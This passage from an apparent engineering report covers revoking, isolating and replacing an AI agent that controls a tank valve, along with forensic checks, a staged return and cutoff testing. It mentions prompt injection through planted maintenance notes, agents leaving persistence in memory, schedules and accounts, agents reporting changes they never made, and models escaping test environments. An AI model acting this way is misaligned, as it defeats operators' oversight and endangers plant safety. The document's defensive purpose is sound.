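where N is the number of loops in manual, a is the time each check takes, T is the time between checks, and f is the fraction of a shift that a person can spend on checks. With 60 loops, two minutes per check, a check every 15 minutes and f at 0.7, the answer is 120/10.5, or 12 people. A normal shift of three could hold about 15 loops.

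Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five employees, once leave and sickness are included. The nine extra posts would need about 45 more employees, and few plants have that many to spare. A plant can fill the posts with engineers and day staff for a weekend, but would struggle to do so for two months.

The formula is somewhat optimistic because it treats the loops as independent. In a distillation column, a correction to one flow disturbs the others, and the operator ends up correcting the effects of earlier corrections. The UK has a more thorough method, CRR348/2001, for plants with major hazards. According to the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements*, the method tests whether a team could cope with the worst incidents and isn't designed to calculate a minimum number of staff. I would use the formula only to rule out plans.

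### The response times that safety practice assumes

Alarm and safety engineers allow people much more time to respond than the tank's time budget does. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says a nuclear plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after the first indication of a fault. Any safety action needed sooner should start automatically. The guidance also cites international figures of 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant. Reactors are hard to diagnose, and ONR lets simpler facilities argue for less time. For the process industries, The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives a typical minimum of 10 to 15 minutes for a response from the control room, but it is an engineering blog and so a weak source.

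For the tank, the time between the 2.3 m alarm and the trip is 140/b seconds, where b is the share of the inflow that the outlet fails to pass. At normal inflow, each standard corresponds to a smallest opening at which a person would still have enough time:

| Time allowed for a person | Smallest outlet opening |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 38% |
| 15 minutes | About 42% |
| 30 minutes | About 46% |
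| 60 minutes | About 48% |

By these standards, a person is a credible safeguard only against small errors. The earlier limit, which kept the agent's commands at 30% or above, leaves a person less than six minutes after the alarm. Raising the limit to 42% would allow 15 minutes but restrict the agent more.

The 30-second countdown before a cut requires far less of the operator than the actions these rules cover, because the cut doesn't depend on a response. European nuclear guidance quoted by ONR allows actions within the 30 minutes if the plant can justify them, has clear written procedures for them and regularly practises them in a full simulator.

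The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also limits how much risk reduction a plant may claim for an operator's response. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant can claim up to a tenfold reduction for an alarm that an operator must act on, as a low-integrity function. To claim more, the plant has to treat the alarm, the operator and the equipment as a safety instrumented system, with the documentation and testing this requires.

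Even the tenfold figure depends on the operator being free to respond. According to a presentation by HSE (2016), an operator who has other demands on their time, or who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor, isn't an independent layer of protection. Both problems could easily arise during a suspected compromise, if the operator is watching the level reading that the agent used while also revoking credentials and ringing the supplier. One person should therefore run the tank while another deals with the agent.

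### Lost skill and lost awareness

Even with enough time, an operator who is out of practice can control the process badly. Bainbridge describes experienced operators who move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while beginners make it oscillate. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automation may perform like a beginner. At the tank, leaving the valve ten points too far open or closed for five minutes moves the level by 0.3 m. If the operator overcorrects by the same amount each time, the level never settles.

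Even a well-practiced operator needs to know what the process has been doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn this. A person who takes over from a suspect agent gets no such time to prepare, and something is probably already wrong with the process.

Operators also can't stay aware of the state of the process just by watching it. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

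Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the loss of awareness by automating a navigation task with an expert system, varying how much control people kept, and then making the system fail. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

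A second experiment was closer to process control. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The automation failed several times, and people recovered less well when it had been carrying out the actions for them. This favours the advisory arrangement, in which an agent recommends a valve opening and the operator enters it, over one in which the operator only watches.

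*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that the few earlier systematic studies had somewhat mixed results on whether a medium degree of automation combines the benefits of high and low automation. These experiments also used simulated tasks and older kinds of automation, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in someone who has worked beside an AI agent for four years.

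Modern AI agents may make the problem worse. Bainbridge argued that people can check a computer's decisions only if they can follow its methods and keep up with its pace. An AI agent's methods may be hard to follow, as the calls from operators during the Yokkaichi trial suggest. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails, though they cite no measurements.

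### Ukraine's grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves at about 3:30 p.m.

According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers then prevented operators from undoing the damage remotely by locking them out of their workstations and loading malicious firmware onto the devices that carried commands to the substations. Even if operators had recovered a workstation, its commands could not have reached the breakers.

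The companies sent engineers to the substations and restored power within six hours. Behr and Sobczak reported in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that this was possible because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. A more modern grid without manual controls would have had to wait for replacement devices.

Restoring power was much quicker than restoring normal operation. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely, and Idaho National Laboratory reports that they were running the substations by hand. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would have taken about 250 employees. Travelling crews would have needed fewer people but responded more slowly to the next fault.

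The case is good evidence for keeping hand-operated equipment, but a breaker is easy to run by hand. It stays closed once someone closes it, so one visit may be enough for days, whereas a valve on a tank with a varying inflow needs another adjustment within minutes.

### Norsk Hydro in 2019

The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro shut down its network and servers after a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. Some of its 170 plants stopped, and others switched to manual operation (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). Briggs wrote this account for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery.

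Four of the five business areas produced close to normal volumes, Hydro says, though with laborious manual procedures. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into components, recovered slowly:

| Date | Extruded Solutions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 50% of capacity | Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019) |
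| A week after the attack | 70 to 80% of production, with one unit almost at a standstill | Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M* |
| 12 April | 85 to 90%, measured by value created | Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* (2019) |

Much of the manual work involved handling orders rather than valves or motors. Hydro's factories weren't directly connected to the company's IT platform, so most could keep producing, but they had lost their order books and customer lists. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that sales staff at one plant put on safety gear and carried paper orders to the people at the machines. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, carried on almost as normal because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed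 every order each Monday.

Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some devices were so automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back and ran them. Molland stopped short of saying that pensioners had saved the company, as some headlines did, but concluded that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and should put some manual controls back. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have.

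Most of the group worked without its normal computers for six to eight weeks. Hydro puts the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, including some 300 to 350 million in the first full week. These figures include lost production and all other costs of the attack, so they are an upper limit on the cost of the manual work. It also helped that Hydro had rehearsed a cyber attack and had detailed plans, although none for an attack this large.

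### What to keep ready

A plant that relies on people as its fallback needs instruments that work without the agent. For the tank, these are the gauge glass and a separately wired level display. Bainbridge relays a still sensible suggestion to use directly wired displays for the main readings and software displays for the detail. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

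Procedures should be kept on paper or on a computer that never joins the network. The procedure for the tank could fit on one page listing the valve opening that balances each inflow, the level at which to stop the pump, and the necessary telephone numbers. Someone has to replace the page whenever the plant changes. Hydro's sales manager was able to work from a binder because he updated it every week.

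Procedures can't cover everything, so every shift, including nights and holidays, needs someone who has run the process by hand. If a plant has five crews and only one such person, nobody on duty has that experience about four-fifths of the time.

The remaining option is to run the process without the agent at regular intervals, either under automatic control or by hand. Switching the tank to its level controller for a day is easy and exercises the controller, but the operator still only watches. Operators need to move the valve themselves to keep their manual skills.

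Bainbridge suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is out of the question. Suppose an agent saves $1 million a year, and someone has to take over by hand once every two years. If a botched takeover costs $200,000, practice pays for itself when it reduces the chance of botching by the amount in the last column:

| Practice by hand | Share of the year | Savings given up | Reduction needed |
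|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes in every eight-hour shift | 6.3% | $62,500 a year | 63 percentage points |
| Two hours a month for each of five crews | 1.4% | $14,000 a year | 14 points |
| One eight-hour shift a year for each crew | 0.5% | $4,600 a year | 5 points |

Practice in every shift seems hard to justify here unless operators would almost certainly fail at manual control without it. Two hours a month seems a reasonable starting point. Neither of Endsley's experiments measured how much skill a given amount of practice preserves, so a plant has to adjust the interval based on how its own operators perform in drills. Much more practice is justified if a failed takeover could injure someone.

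An operator who is out of practice may upset the process while practising manual control. The crew should start when conditions are steady, take one loop at a time and have the level controller ready to take back the valve. For fast or dangerous processes, a simulator is a better place to learn. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach a plant's basic behaviour, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

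Unplanned outages also give crews some practice, but if the agent's model fails nine times a year, each of five crews sees fewer than two failures on average and can't choose when they happen. A plant that can't spare even two hours a month for practice should stop relying on manual control as its fallback, and either pay for a conventional controller or accept a trip.

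## What must be checked after the cut, and when may the agent return?

Once the level controller or a person is holding the tank level steady, staff can look for what the agent left behind. Some of these checks are urgent because the fallback may be running on settings that the agent was able to change before it was cut off.

### What an agent can leave behind

The tank's agent is defined to write only the valve opening. An agent with wider permissions, or an attacker who used the agent's server to reach other machines, could have changed much more.

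| What may have changed | Example at the tank | Trusted copy | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoints and tuning | Level setpoint raised from 2.0 m to 2.8 m | Approved settings | Within minutes |
| Alarm limits | High-level alarm raised from 2.3 m to 2.9 m | Approved alarm list | Within minutes |
| Schedules and recipes | A command to set the outlet to 30% at 2 a.m. | Production plan | Before the next scheduled action |
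| Control logic | A new line that ignores an alarm | Offline copy of the program | Before anyone relies on the PLC |
| Accounts, keys and firewall rules | A second account that can write to the valve | Record of identities, reviewed rules | The same day |
| The agent's own memory | A note that levels near 3 m are normal | An earlier copy | Before the agent restarts |

If the alarm is set at 2.9 m and the outlet closes, the alarm would sound after 180 seconds, only 20 seconds before the trip. That is too late, because the decision, cut and handover take 75 seconds. A setpoint of 2.8 m is just as urgent, because the level controller would itself fill the tank to within 20 cm of the trip level.

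To check the logic, an engineer uses a computer that the agent could never reach to read the running program out of the PLC and compare it with the offline copy. NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) lists this comparison as one way to check backups. The engineer must also compare the values in the PLC's memory, since a setpoint can change while the program stays the same.

Many differences will be legitimate, such as a setpoint that an operator adjusted last month. OT Security Notes' *Backup Recovery* (2026) recommends a full backup immediately before and after every change to control logic. A plant that does this has a pair of copies for each approved change, which makes an unexplained difference much easier to spot.

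A process that runs normally is poor evidence that its control program is clean. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and others, 2026) describes a US site where attackers loaded a program that kept its ordinary downstream function but overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. The agencies also found disabled shutdown and alarm logic, and false data on operator screens. Some changes were in reusable code modules, so an engineer who compared only the main program would miss them. These attackers were people, but an AI agent with the same access could make the same changes.

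The trusted copy has to be older than the tampering. If an attacker got in three weeks ago and the plant keeps two weeks of nightly backups, every backup may contain the attacker's changes. NIST's guide suggests write-once storage and hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) that staff check before restoring anything.

A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed. Macrium's *NIST just set the bar for OT recovery*, a backup vendor's blog, points out that an intact program can still be dangerous if the process has changed since. Suppose the plant has replaced a level sensor that measured 0 to 4 m with one that measures 0 to 5 m. A program from before the change would read a true level of 2.5 m as 2.0 m, and its 2.3 m alarm would sound at a true level of about 2.88 m.

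Plants without a clean copy have to rebuild the program by hand, which takes days to weeks according to Copia's *10 Things Every Water Utility Should Know*. Copia is a vendor with a commercial interest in that estimate, but it also cites a 2025 SANS finding that full recovery takes more than a month in one in five OT incidents. A fallback may therefore have to run for more than a month.

### Restoring a controller without upsetting the process

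Loading a whole program into a PLC usually requires stopping the PLC, and nothing adjusts the valve while it's stopped. Suppose the load takes three minutes. The level hardly moves if the valve holds at 50% and the inflow is steady, but it rises from 2.0 m to 2.9 m if the valve closes when the PLC stops.

The restart can be dangerous too, because a newly loaded program may begin with its stored values at zero. With an integral term of zero, the level controller would open the valve to only 18% at 2.9 m, and the tank would trip about half a minute later. Even correcting one setting can make the valve jump. If the level has settled at 2.8 m and someone changes the setpoint back to 2.0 m in one step, the valve immediately opens by another 16 percentage points.

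OT Security Notes' *OT Incident Response* (2026) warns that standard office responses, including restoring from backup, can cause serious harm in OT. For the tank, someone could disconnect the valve's motor and hold the valve at 50% with the handwheel during the load. Lowering the level to 1.0 m beforehand would add protection, because three minutes with the outlet closed would then raise it only to 1.9 m. Engineers should also set the integral term to 50% before the controller takes over the valve.

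For the PLC itself, OT Security Notes' *Recovery Procedures* (2026) gives this order:

1. Check the hardware for tampering and reset it if possible.
2. Reload the firmware, the PLC's built-in software, from a verified vendor source.
3. Load the clean program and compare its checksum with the trusted copy.
4. Test it in simulation if the PLC allows this.
5. Reconnect the inputs and outputs carefully, checking each signal.

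Firmware comes before the program because altered firmware could run something other than what the engineers loaded. A spare PLC makes this easier because engineers can do the first four steps on a bench while the process runs on its fallback, then swap the two units and keep the old one as evidence.

The FBI, CISA and others advise owners of Rockwell Automation PLCs to set the controller's physical switch to the run position after the restore, because that position blocks remote changes to the program. Staff should also set off the alarms to test them, since an alarm that looks right on the screen may no longer work.

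### Saving evidence without delaying the cut

Investigators want the suspect server left as it was, but the operator has 100 seconds to stop the agent. Copying 64 gigabytes of memory at 200 megabytes per second takes more than five minutes, so the operator has to cut the agent off before copying the memory.

Cutting the agent off at the gateway first preserves most of the evidence, because the server keeps running with its memory intact, including any trace of a planted instruction. In a planned removal, the blocked agent can then save its work and close its files. But if anyone suspects a compromise, staff should quarantine and copy the server before letting the agent shut down, because it might delete files that investigators need.

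Loading a clean program onto a PLC also destroys evidence by overwriting the altered one, so an engineer should save the PLC's contents first, unless the process is in danger. *Incident response in process automation* proposes judging every response by its effect on the safety and controllability of the live process, and an engineer who doesn't have time for both steps can use that test to choose between them. By the same test, investigators can't leave a suspect agent connected to the valve to see what it does next.

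*Everyone Needs AIR* (2025) finds that OT standards emphasise preserving evidence but don't specify which data to capture, and it proposes 25 items for reporting any OT incident. For AI systems, RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* repeats an industry coalition's list of four records: prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to memory. A plant with an agent also needs the historian data, operator logs and alarm records listed in NetWitness' *OT Incident Response*, because the AI records would show what the agent did but not what happened to the tank.

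| What to save | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Every command at the gateway, accepted or refused | What the agent tried and what reached the PLC |
| Tool calls and their results | Other actions, such as scheduling a command |
| Prompts, with any documents the agent read | An instruction that someone planted |
| The model's answers, version and settings | Whether the model chose the command |
| The agent's memory | A false note that could mislead it again |
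| Sign-ins and use of credentials | The agent's key in use on another machine |
| Level, inflow, valve position, alarms and operators' notes | What physically happened |
| The PLC's program and settings as found | What someone changed |

The plant has to record most of this continuously, because nobody can recreate it after an incident. The storage is affordable. If the model receives a request every 2 seconds, and each request and its answer together take 20 kilobytes, a year of records comes to about 315 gigabytes. A supplier that hosts the model may hold some records that the plant doesn't, and the contract should specify how long the supplier keeps them.

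The agent must not be able to edit or delete the records, and its own reports can't replace them, since agents in Joo and Kim's trial reported changes they had never made. The gateway and the PLC should write their own logs and send them over a one-way link to a store where the agent has no account. Each entry should include the number the PLC attached to the reading. If two clocks differ by 10 seconds, about five commands fall within the gap, but the number still links each command to the reading that led to it.

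### Finding the cause

With these records, investigators can trace the command that closed the outlet back to its source:

1. If the gateway received the command but the agent runtime never sent it, someone else probably used the agent's credential.
2. If the model answered "48%" and the runtime sent 0%, the fault is in the runtime, or someone has altered it.
3. If the model did answer 0%, the prompt may contain an injected instruction. This is text that someone planted in material the agent reads, such as a maintenance note that tells it to close the outlet for cleaning.
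4. If the prompt was clean, the level reading may have been false, and the model may have responded sensibly to it.
5. If the reading was right too, either the model made a mistake or closing the outlet was reasonable and the alarm was false.

A repair that works for one cause can be useless for another:

| Cause | Repair | What wouldn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Replace the keys and close the leak | A different model |
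| Injected instruction | Remove the text from its source and from the agent's memory; restrict what the agent reads | New keys |
| Faulty model | Return to an earlier version or retrain; tighten the limits | New keys or a rebuilt server |
| False alarm | Correct the monitor | Any change to the agent |

After a key is stolen, the gateway should keep refusing the old key and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries it, since an attempt may mean that the attacker is still there.

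NIST plans separate work on attacks against AI systems and on AI misuse and malfunction, according to its workshop slides *AI Incident Response*, but investigators at a plant may have to cover both. If missing records keep them from tracing the cause, they have to assume several causes at once, so they rebuild the server, replace the keys, clear the agent's memory and treat the model as suspect.

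### The October 2026 practices

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For response, the agencies call for organisations to collect and analyse evidence and to shut down undesired activity. The only recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or a test offline. They want executives, once informed of the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart.

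The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. They focus on models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026). NSA (2026) still encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. Johnson says they came after a summer in which several AI companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

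The agencies advise organisations to map and restrict "persistence mechanisms", the ways an agent's activity could continue or resume. At the tank, these include scheduled commands, extra accounts and notes in the agent's memory. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. If the monitor stops the agent from closing the outlet at 2.7 m, the tank is unharmed, but the plant should still trace the command.

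The advice on executives applies better to restarting the agent than to pausing it. An operator acting alone must be able to cut off the agent immediately. Its return has no deadline, so the plant manager can wait until a process engineer and a security specialist have both agreed to it.

Containment applies only partly here, because the tank's agent has to reach the valve to be useful, while an AI company can keep a test agent away from physical equipment altogether. Verifying containment would show only that the agent can't reach anything else. The plant also needs evidence that the agent's valve commands are sound before it hands over the valve again.

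### A staged return

Before the agent returns, staff should fix the cause, finish checking for leftover changes, and retest the cut and the fallback. The agent then regains its authority in stages. The periods and limits here are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Answer recorded readings on a machine with no route to the plant | The repaired agent gets through 300 replays of the incident without repeating the bad command |
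| Read-only | Receive live readings, while its commands go only to a log | One week with no command that the monitor would have refused and no unexpected connection |
| Advice | Recommend a valve opening every 15 minutes, which an operator may enter | Two weeks in which every crew has used it and an engineer can explain each rejected recommendation |
| Limited control | Set the valve between 42% and 58%, with an engineer present | Two weeks with no handover that the agent caused |

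The replay should include the version of the agent that failed. If that version doesn't repeat the bad command either, the replay can't show whether the repair worked. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one clean run proves little. After 300 clean runs, engineers can be about 95% confident that the repaired agent would repeat the mistake less than 1% of the time in those conditions, but that is still weak reassurance about an agent that sends 43,200 commands a day.

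A recording also doesn't change in response to the agent's commands. If the repaired agent opens the valve, the recorded level keeps rising as it did originally, so engineers need a simulation to see what the new commands would have done.

In the read-only stage, the gateway refuses all the agent's commands. A week without problems is limited evidence, because a fault that appears about once a month would probably not show up in that time. The week should therefore include some changes in inflow.

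The Yokkaichi model gave advice for six months before it first controlled the valves. Two weeks may be enough for an agent that the crews already know, but a new model needs longer. No operator can approve a command every 2 seconds, so the agent must work more slowly in this stage, and its fast control remains untested until the next stage. Operators who accept all recommendations within a few seconds aren't really checking them.

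The valve limits in the last stage leave time for a person to respond if the level controller fails. At the lower limit, the person has the 15 minutes after the alarm that safety practice assumes for a response. With the valve at 58%, the tank takes about 42 minutes to empty from 2.0 m. If the agent fails a condition at any stage, the level controller keeps or regains control of the valve, and the investigation reopens.

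Requiring every stage after a false alarm would be a mistake. If the agent saves $1 million a year, six weeks without it cost about $115,000. That would raise the cost of a needless cut from $20,000 to roughly $135,000 and the probability of compromise that justifies a cut from 1% to about 6%, so operators would have good reason to hesitate. When the trace clearly shows a false alarm, the agent can return the same day after a short replay.

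The agent may also return quickly after a credential theft if the records show that the model and the runtime were sound. It would need a rebuilt server, new keys and perhaps a day in read-only mode. After an injected instruction or a model fault, the agent should go through every stage. If investigators never find the cause, the plant can keep the agent at the advice stage, where most industrial agents already work.

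## How should revocation, isolation and fallback be tested?

Before the agent regains control of the tank's valve, staff have to show that they can cut it off again. Most of the tank's figures so far are calculations. A sticking valve or a forgotten firewall rule could change any of them, so the plant has to measure them.

### What to measure

The limits in the table are illustrative. A plant should write down its own limits before the first test, so that nobody can relax them after seeing a disappointing result.

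| Measure | How to take it at the tank | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cut latency | Time from the order to the last agent command that moves the valve | 5 s in every run |
| Commands after the order | Count at the PLC's output to the valve | Two |
| Largest process deviation | Highest and lowest level in the run | 2.7 m if the outlet closed |
| Time to steady operation | Time until the level stays within 10 cm of its setpoint | 15 minutes |
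| Services lost by accident | Everything else that stops working | None |
| Needless cuts | Cuts of a healthy agent in normal running | One a year, apart from model outages |

The median is a poor measure of cut latency. If nineteen cuts take 2 seconds and one takes 150, the median is still 2 seconds. But the other stages need 100 seconds of the 200-second time budget, which leaves 100 seconds for the cut, so the slow one would trip the tank.

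A system's design can make its worst-case revocation time longer than its typical one. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tests a checkpoint for AI agents' cloud operations that polls a revocation service every 5 seconds. After a revocation, the checkpoint took 2.6 seconds on average to refuse all requests, and 5.2 seconds at worst. A revocation that arrives just after a poll has to wait for the next one, so testers should time some revocations to arrive then.

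It also matters where the plant counts commands. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system of 16 cloud machines in which an identity server sends revocations to two receivers, and each receiver passes them on to four gateways. They blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways never got them and carried out all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The share is about half because half the gateways were cut off, so it doesn't show how often such a fault occurs.

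An operator's screen could therefore show "revoked" while the agent still controls the valve. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing calls and an independent record shows that no call took effect during a set period. They tried simpler rules on eight cases, only one of which was complete. A rule based on the receiver's stored copy wrongly passed the other seven, and one based on the gateways' confirmations wrongly passed five. At the tank, the independent record is the PLC's output and the measured valve position.

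"Steady" also needs a definition. After the closed-outlet incident, the level controller brings the tank level to within 10 cm of the 2.0 m setpoint about 10 minutes after the peak and keeps it there. If "steady" means within 5 cm, the same recovery takes about 50 minutes, because the level first dips nearly 7 cm below the setpoint.

To find services lost by accident, staff can list everything that shares a server, an account or a network path with the agent, and check each item during the cut. In a simple version of this check described in *Optional Traps* (2026), a legitimate client kept sending requests to a gateway while an alert revoked another client, and all 100 of the legitimate client's requests went through.

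The rate of needless cuts takes the longest to measure. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a monitor checked the network traffic of a small sensor device and wrongly flagged 2.9% of 137 one-minute windows of normal traffic. At that rate it would flag about 42 windows a day. The system acts only after three flagged windows in a row, which would happen about once a month if the false flags were independent. But each score covers four minutes of traffic, so neighbouring scores share most of their data and false flags probably cluster. Measuring the real rate requires counting actual cuts over months of normal running, far longer than 137 minutes.

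### From the meeting room to the live plant

No single kind of test can provide all six measurements. Cheap tests don't include the equipment, and tests on the running plant can't include the most harmful commands.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Who would order the cut, whom they would ring, gaps in the procedure | Whether any equipment works |
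| Simulation | The level under thousands of combinations of inflow, level and delay | Real delays, wiring errors, anything the model omits |
| Real controllers with a simulated process | Cut latency, late commands, handover, false readings | A sticking valve, the plant's own network traffic |
| Acceptance test | Wiring, switches, alarms and valve travel as installed | Behaviour in production, the effect of later changes |
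| Limited live test | The whole chain with real liquid and a real crew | Harmful commands, rare conditions |

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend a similar order for testing AI systems in general. Operators would start on equipment built for testing, move to more realistic set-ups that include real hardware, and continue testing in production only after enough testing elsewhere.

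In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an incident talk through one. For the tank this might take an hour, and it could reveal that the night operator believes a manager has to approve the cut. The plant can fix that the same afternoon. Participants tend to assume that the button works, so the exercise is of little use for finding out how many seconds the cut takes.

A simulation can run the tank's equation for every inflow from 0.05 to 0.20 m³/s and every starting level, and find the combinations in which the fallback acts too late. It is least reliable on timing. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) tested language models as controllers on a heated rig and on a digital twin of it. The models took longer to answer on the physical rig, and the delay varied more. During the delay, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the rig drifted from the state the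 model expected. A plant should measure delays on the real agent runtime and hosted model, and use them in the simulation.

The third stage, which engineers call hardware in the loop, is the most useful for the tank. The plant puts a spare PLC and a spare gateway on a bench, with the same programs and settings as the real ones. A computer then takes the place of the tank:

1. It reads the valve command from the PLC's output.
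2. It calculates the new level from the tank's equation, perhaps ten times a second.
3. It sends that level to the PLC as the same electrical signal that the sensor would produce.
4. It records every command and level with one clock.

When a real PLC is connected to a simulated process, it receives the same signals as it would in the plant, but an overflow does no damage. Between runs, the testers have to reset everything, including the level, the queue, the tokens and the controller's stored values, because a leftover integral term from one run could spoil the next. *PLCBench*, which uses this setup, automates both the reset and a check that it worked.

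A healthy agent is too easy a test because it stops when asked, so the bench should also use a stand-in program that ignores stop messages, repeats refused commands, and tries old tokens and other routes to the PLC. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend red teaming with several agents and "chaos testing", which means deliberately breaking parts of a running system. They also warn that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which is another reason to test the cutoff with a program that misbehaves every time.

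An acceptance test checks the equipment as installed. Before the tank goes into service, engineers can fill it with water, turn the wired switch, trace each signal to the right terminal and time the valve from closed to fully open. If the valve is slower than assumed, they have to recalculate the thresholds.

### Testing a plant that can't stop

Many plants run for years between shutdowns. The UK NCSC wants owners to test isolation plans regularly without affecting their services, and to have a clear and tested procedure for manual operation. Owners can do most of this by testing revocation, isolation and fallback separately.

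For the tank, engineers can create a test identity whose commands the PLC copies to an unused memory location instead of the valve. They send commands under that identity, press the button and measure how long afterward the last command arrives. This tests the button, the gateway and the network without moving anything. In a separate test, they transfer control of the valve from the healthy agent to the level controller while the level is steady.

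Tests that each cover part of the path have to overlap. If one test runs from the button to the gateway and another from the PLC to the valve, neither covers the link between the gateway and the PLC. Someone also has to disable the test identity afterwards, or it becomes one more account an attacker could steal.

The valve needs its own test because the agent never opens it beyond 80% in normal running, but the fallback may need it fully open. Moving it from 50% to 100% and back takes about 30 seconds and lowers the level by less than 8 cm, which the tank can easily tolerate if the equipment downstream can take the flow. On a long pipeline, engineers may be able to move a valve only a little, which shows that it isn't stuck but not that it can move through its full range.

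After these tests, the plant can try the whole chain once in a planned window. The test starts with a steady inflow, the level at 2.0 m, and a second person at the panel. A stand-in for the agent moves the valve to 45% instead of closing it, so the level rises by 0.5 mm per second, a tenth as fast as it would with the outlet closed. The operator then orders the cut, and the level controller should take over.

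If the level reaches 2.2 m, which would take nearly seven minutes, the crew abandons the test. They need two ways to recover, setting the valve to 50% from the panel and restoring the healthy agent's access. If both failed and the valve stayed at 45%, the tank would still take 33 minutes to go from its starting level to the trip point. Someone could walk to the valve and correct it with the handwheel in about two minutes.

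Isolation tests can grow in the same way. The plant closes the border of the agent's zone for one minute, then an hour, and later a whole shift that includes a changeover, because that is when the loss of a login service would show up. CISA encourages this kind of practice through CI Fortify, an initiative launched in May 2026. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), the initiative asks critical infrastructure operators to plan for disconnecting from business and third-party networks, and to practise replacing systems or switching to manual ones if isolation fails.

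Outages of the hosted model test the watchdog and the level controller for free, but not the button or the gateway's block.

### A test set for the tank

These six tests cover the conditions in which the tank's design seems most likely to fail. All except the night-shift test should run on the bench first, and the false-reading test should run only there. Each bench test should also run at high inflow and from starting levels near the edge of the recoverable range.

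| Test | Set-up | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Cut during a valve movement | The agent is closing the outlet from 50%, and the order comes as the valve passes 35% | Within 15 s the valve is back at 50%, give or take two points, and the level has moved less than 10 cm |
| Identity service down | Staff disconnect the authorization server, then press the button | The gateway refuses the agent within 5 s, and still does after a restart and after the server returns |
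| Commands queued | Two commands are waiting, and a scheduled one falls due in ten minutes | No agent command moves the valve more than 5 s after the order, including the scheduled one |
| Second agent with delegated rights | It holds a ten-minute right to the valve and its own right to read the inflow | The gateway refuses its valve commands within 5 s and accepts all its inflow requests |
| False sensor reading | The outlet closes while the main level signal stays at 2.0 m | An alarm sounds within 60 s, the level controller uses the second sensor, and the true level peaks below 2.7 m |
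| Night shift | At 3 a.m. the test leader sets off the alarm without warning the operator | The operator orders the cut within 30 s without ringing anyone, and confirms within five minutes that the level controller has the valve |

In the first test, control transfers while the valve is still moving, so the valve's position may differ from its last commanded position. If the controller taking over starts from the wrong value, the valve jumps.

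The plant should also run the test with the identity service down and without pressing the button. The gateway should then accept the agent for the ten minutes that its local policy allows, and hand over smoothly when that time ends. *Sovereign Execution Broker* tested its checkpoint in 1,000 cases of a lost connection to the revocation service, and the checkpoint refused requests in all of them once its stored information had expired.

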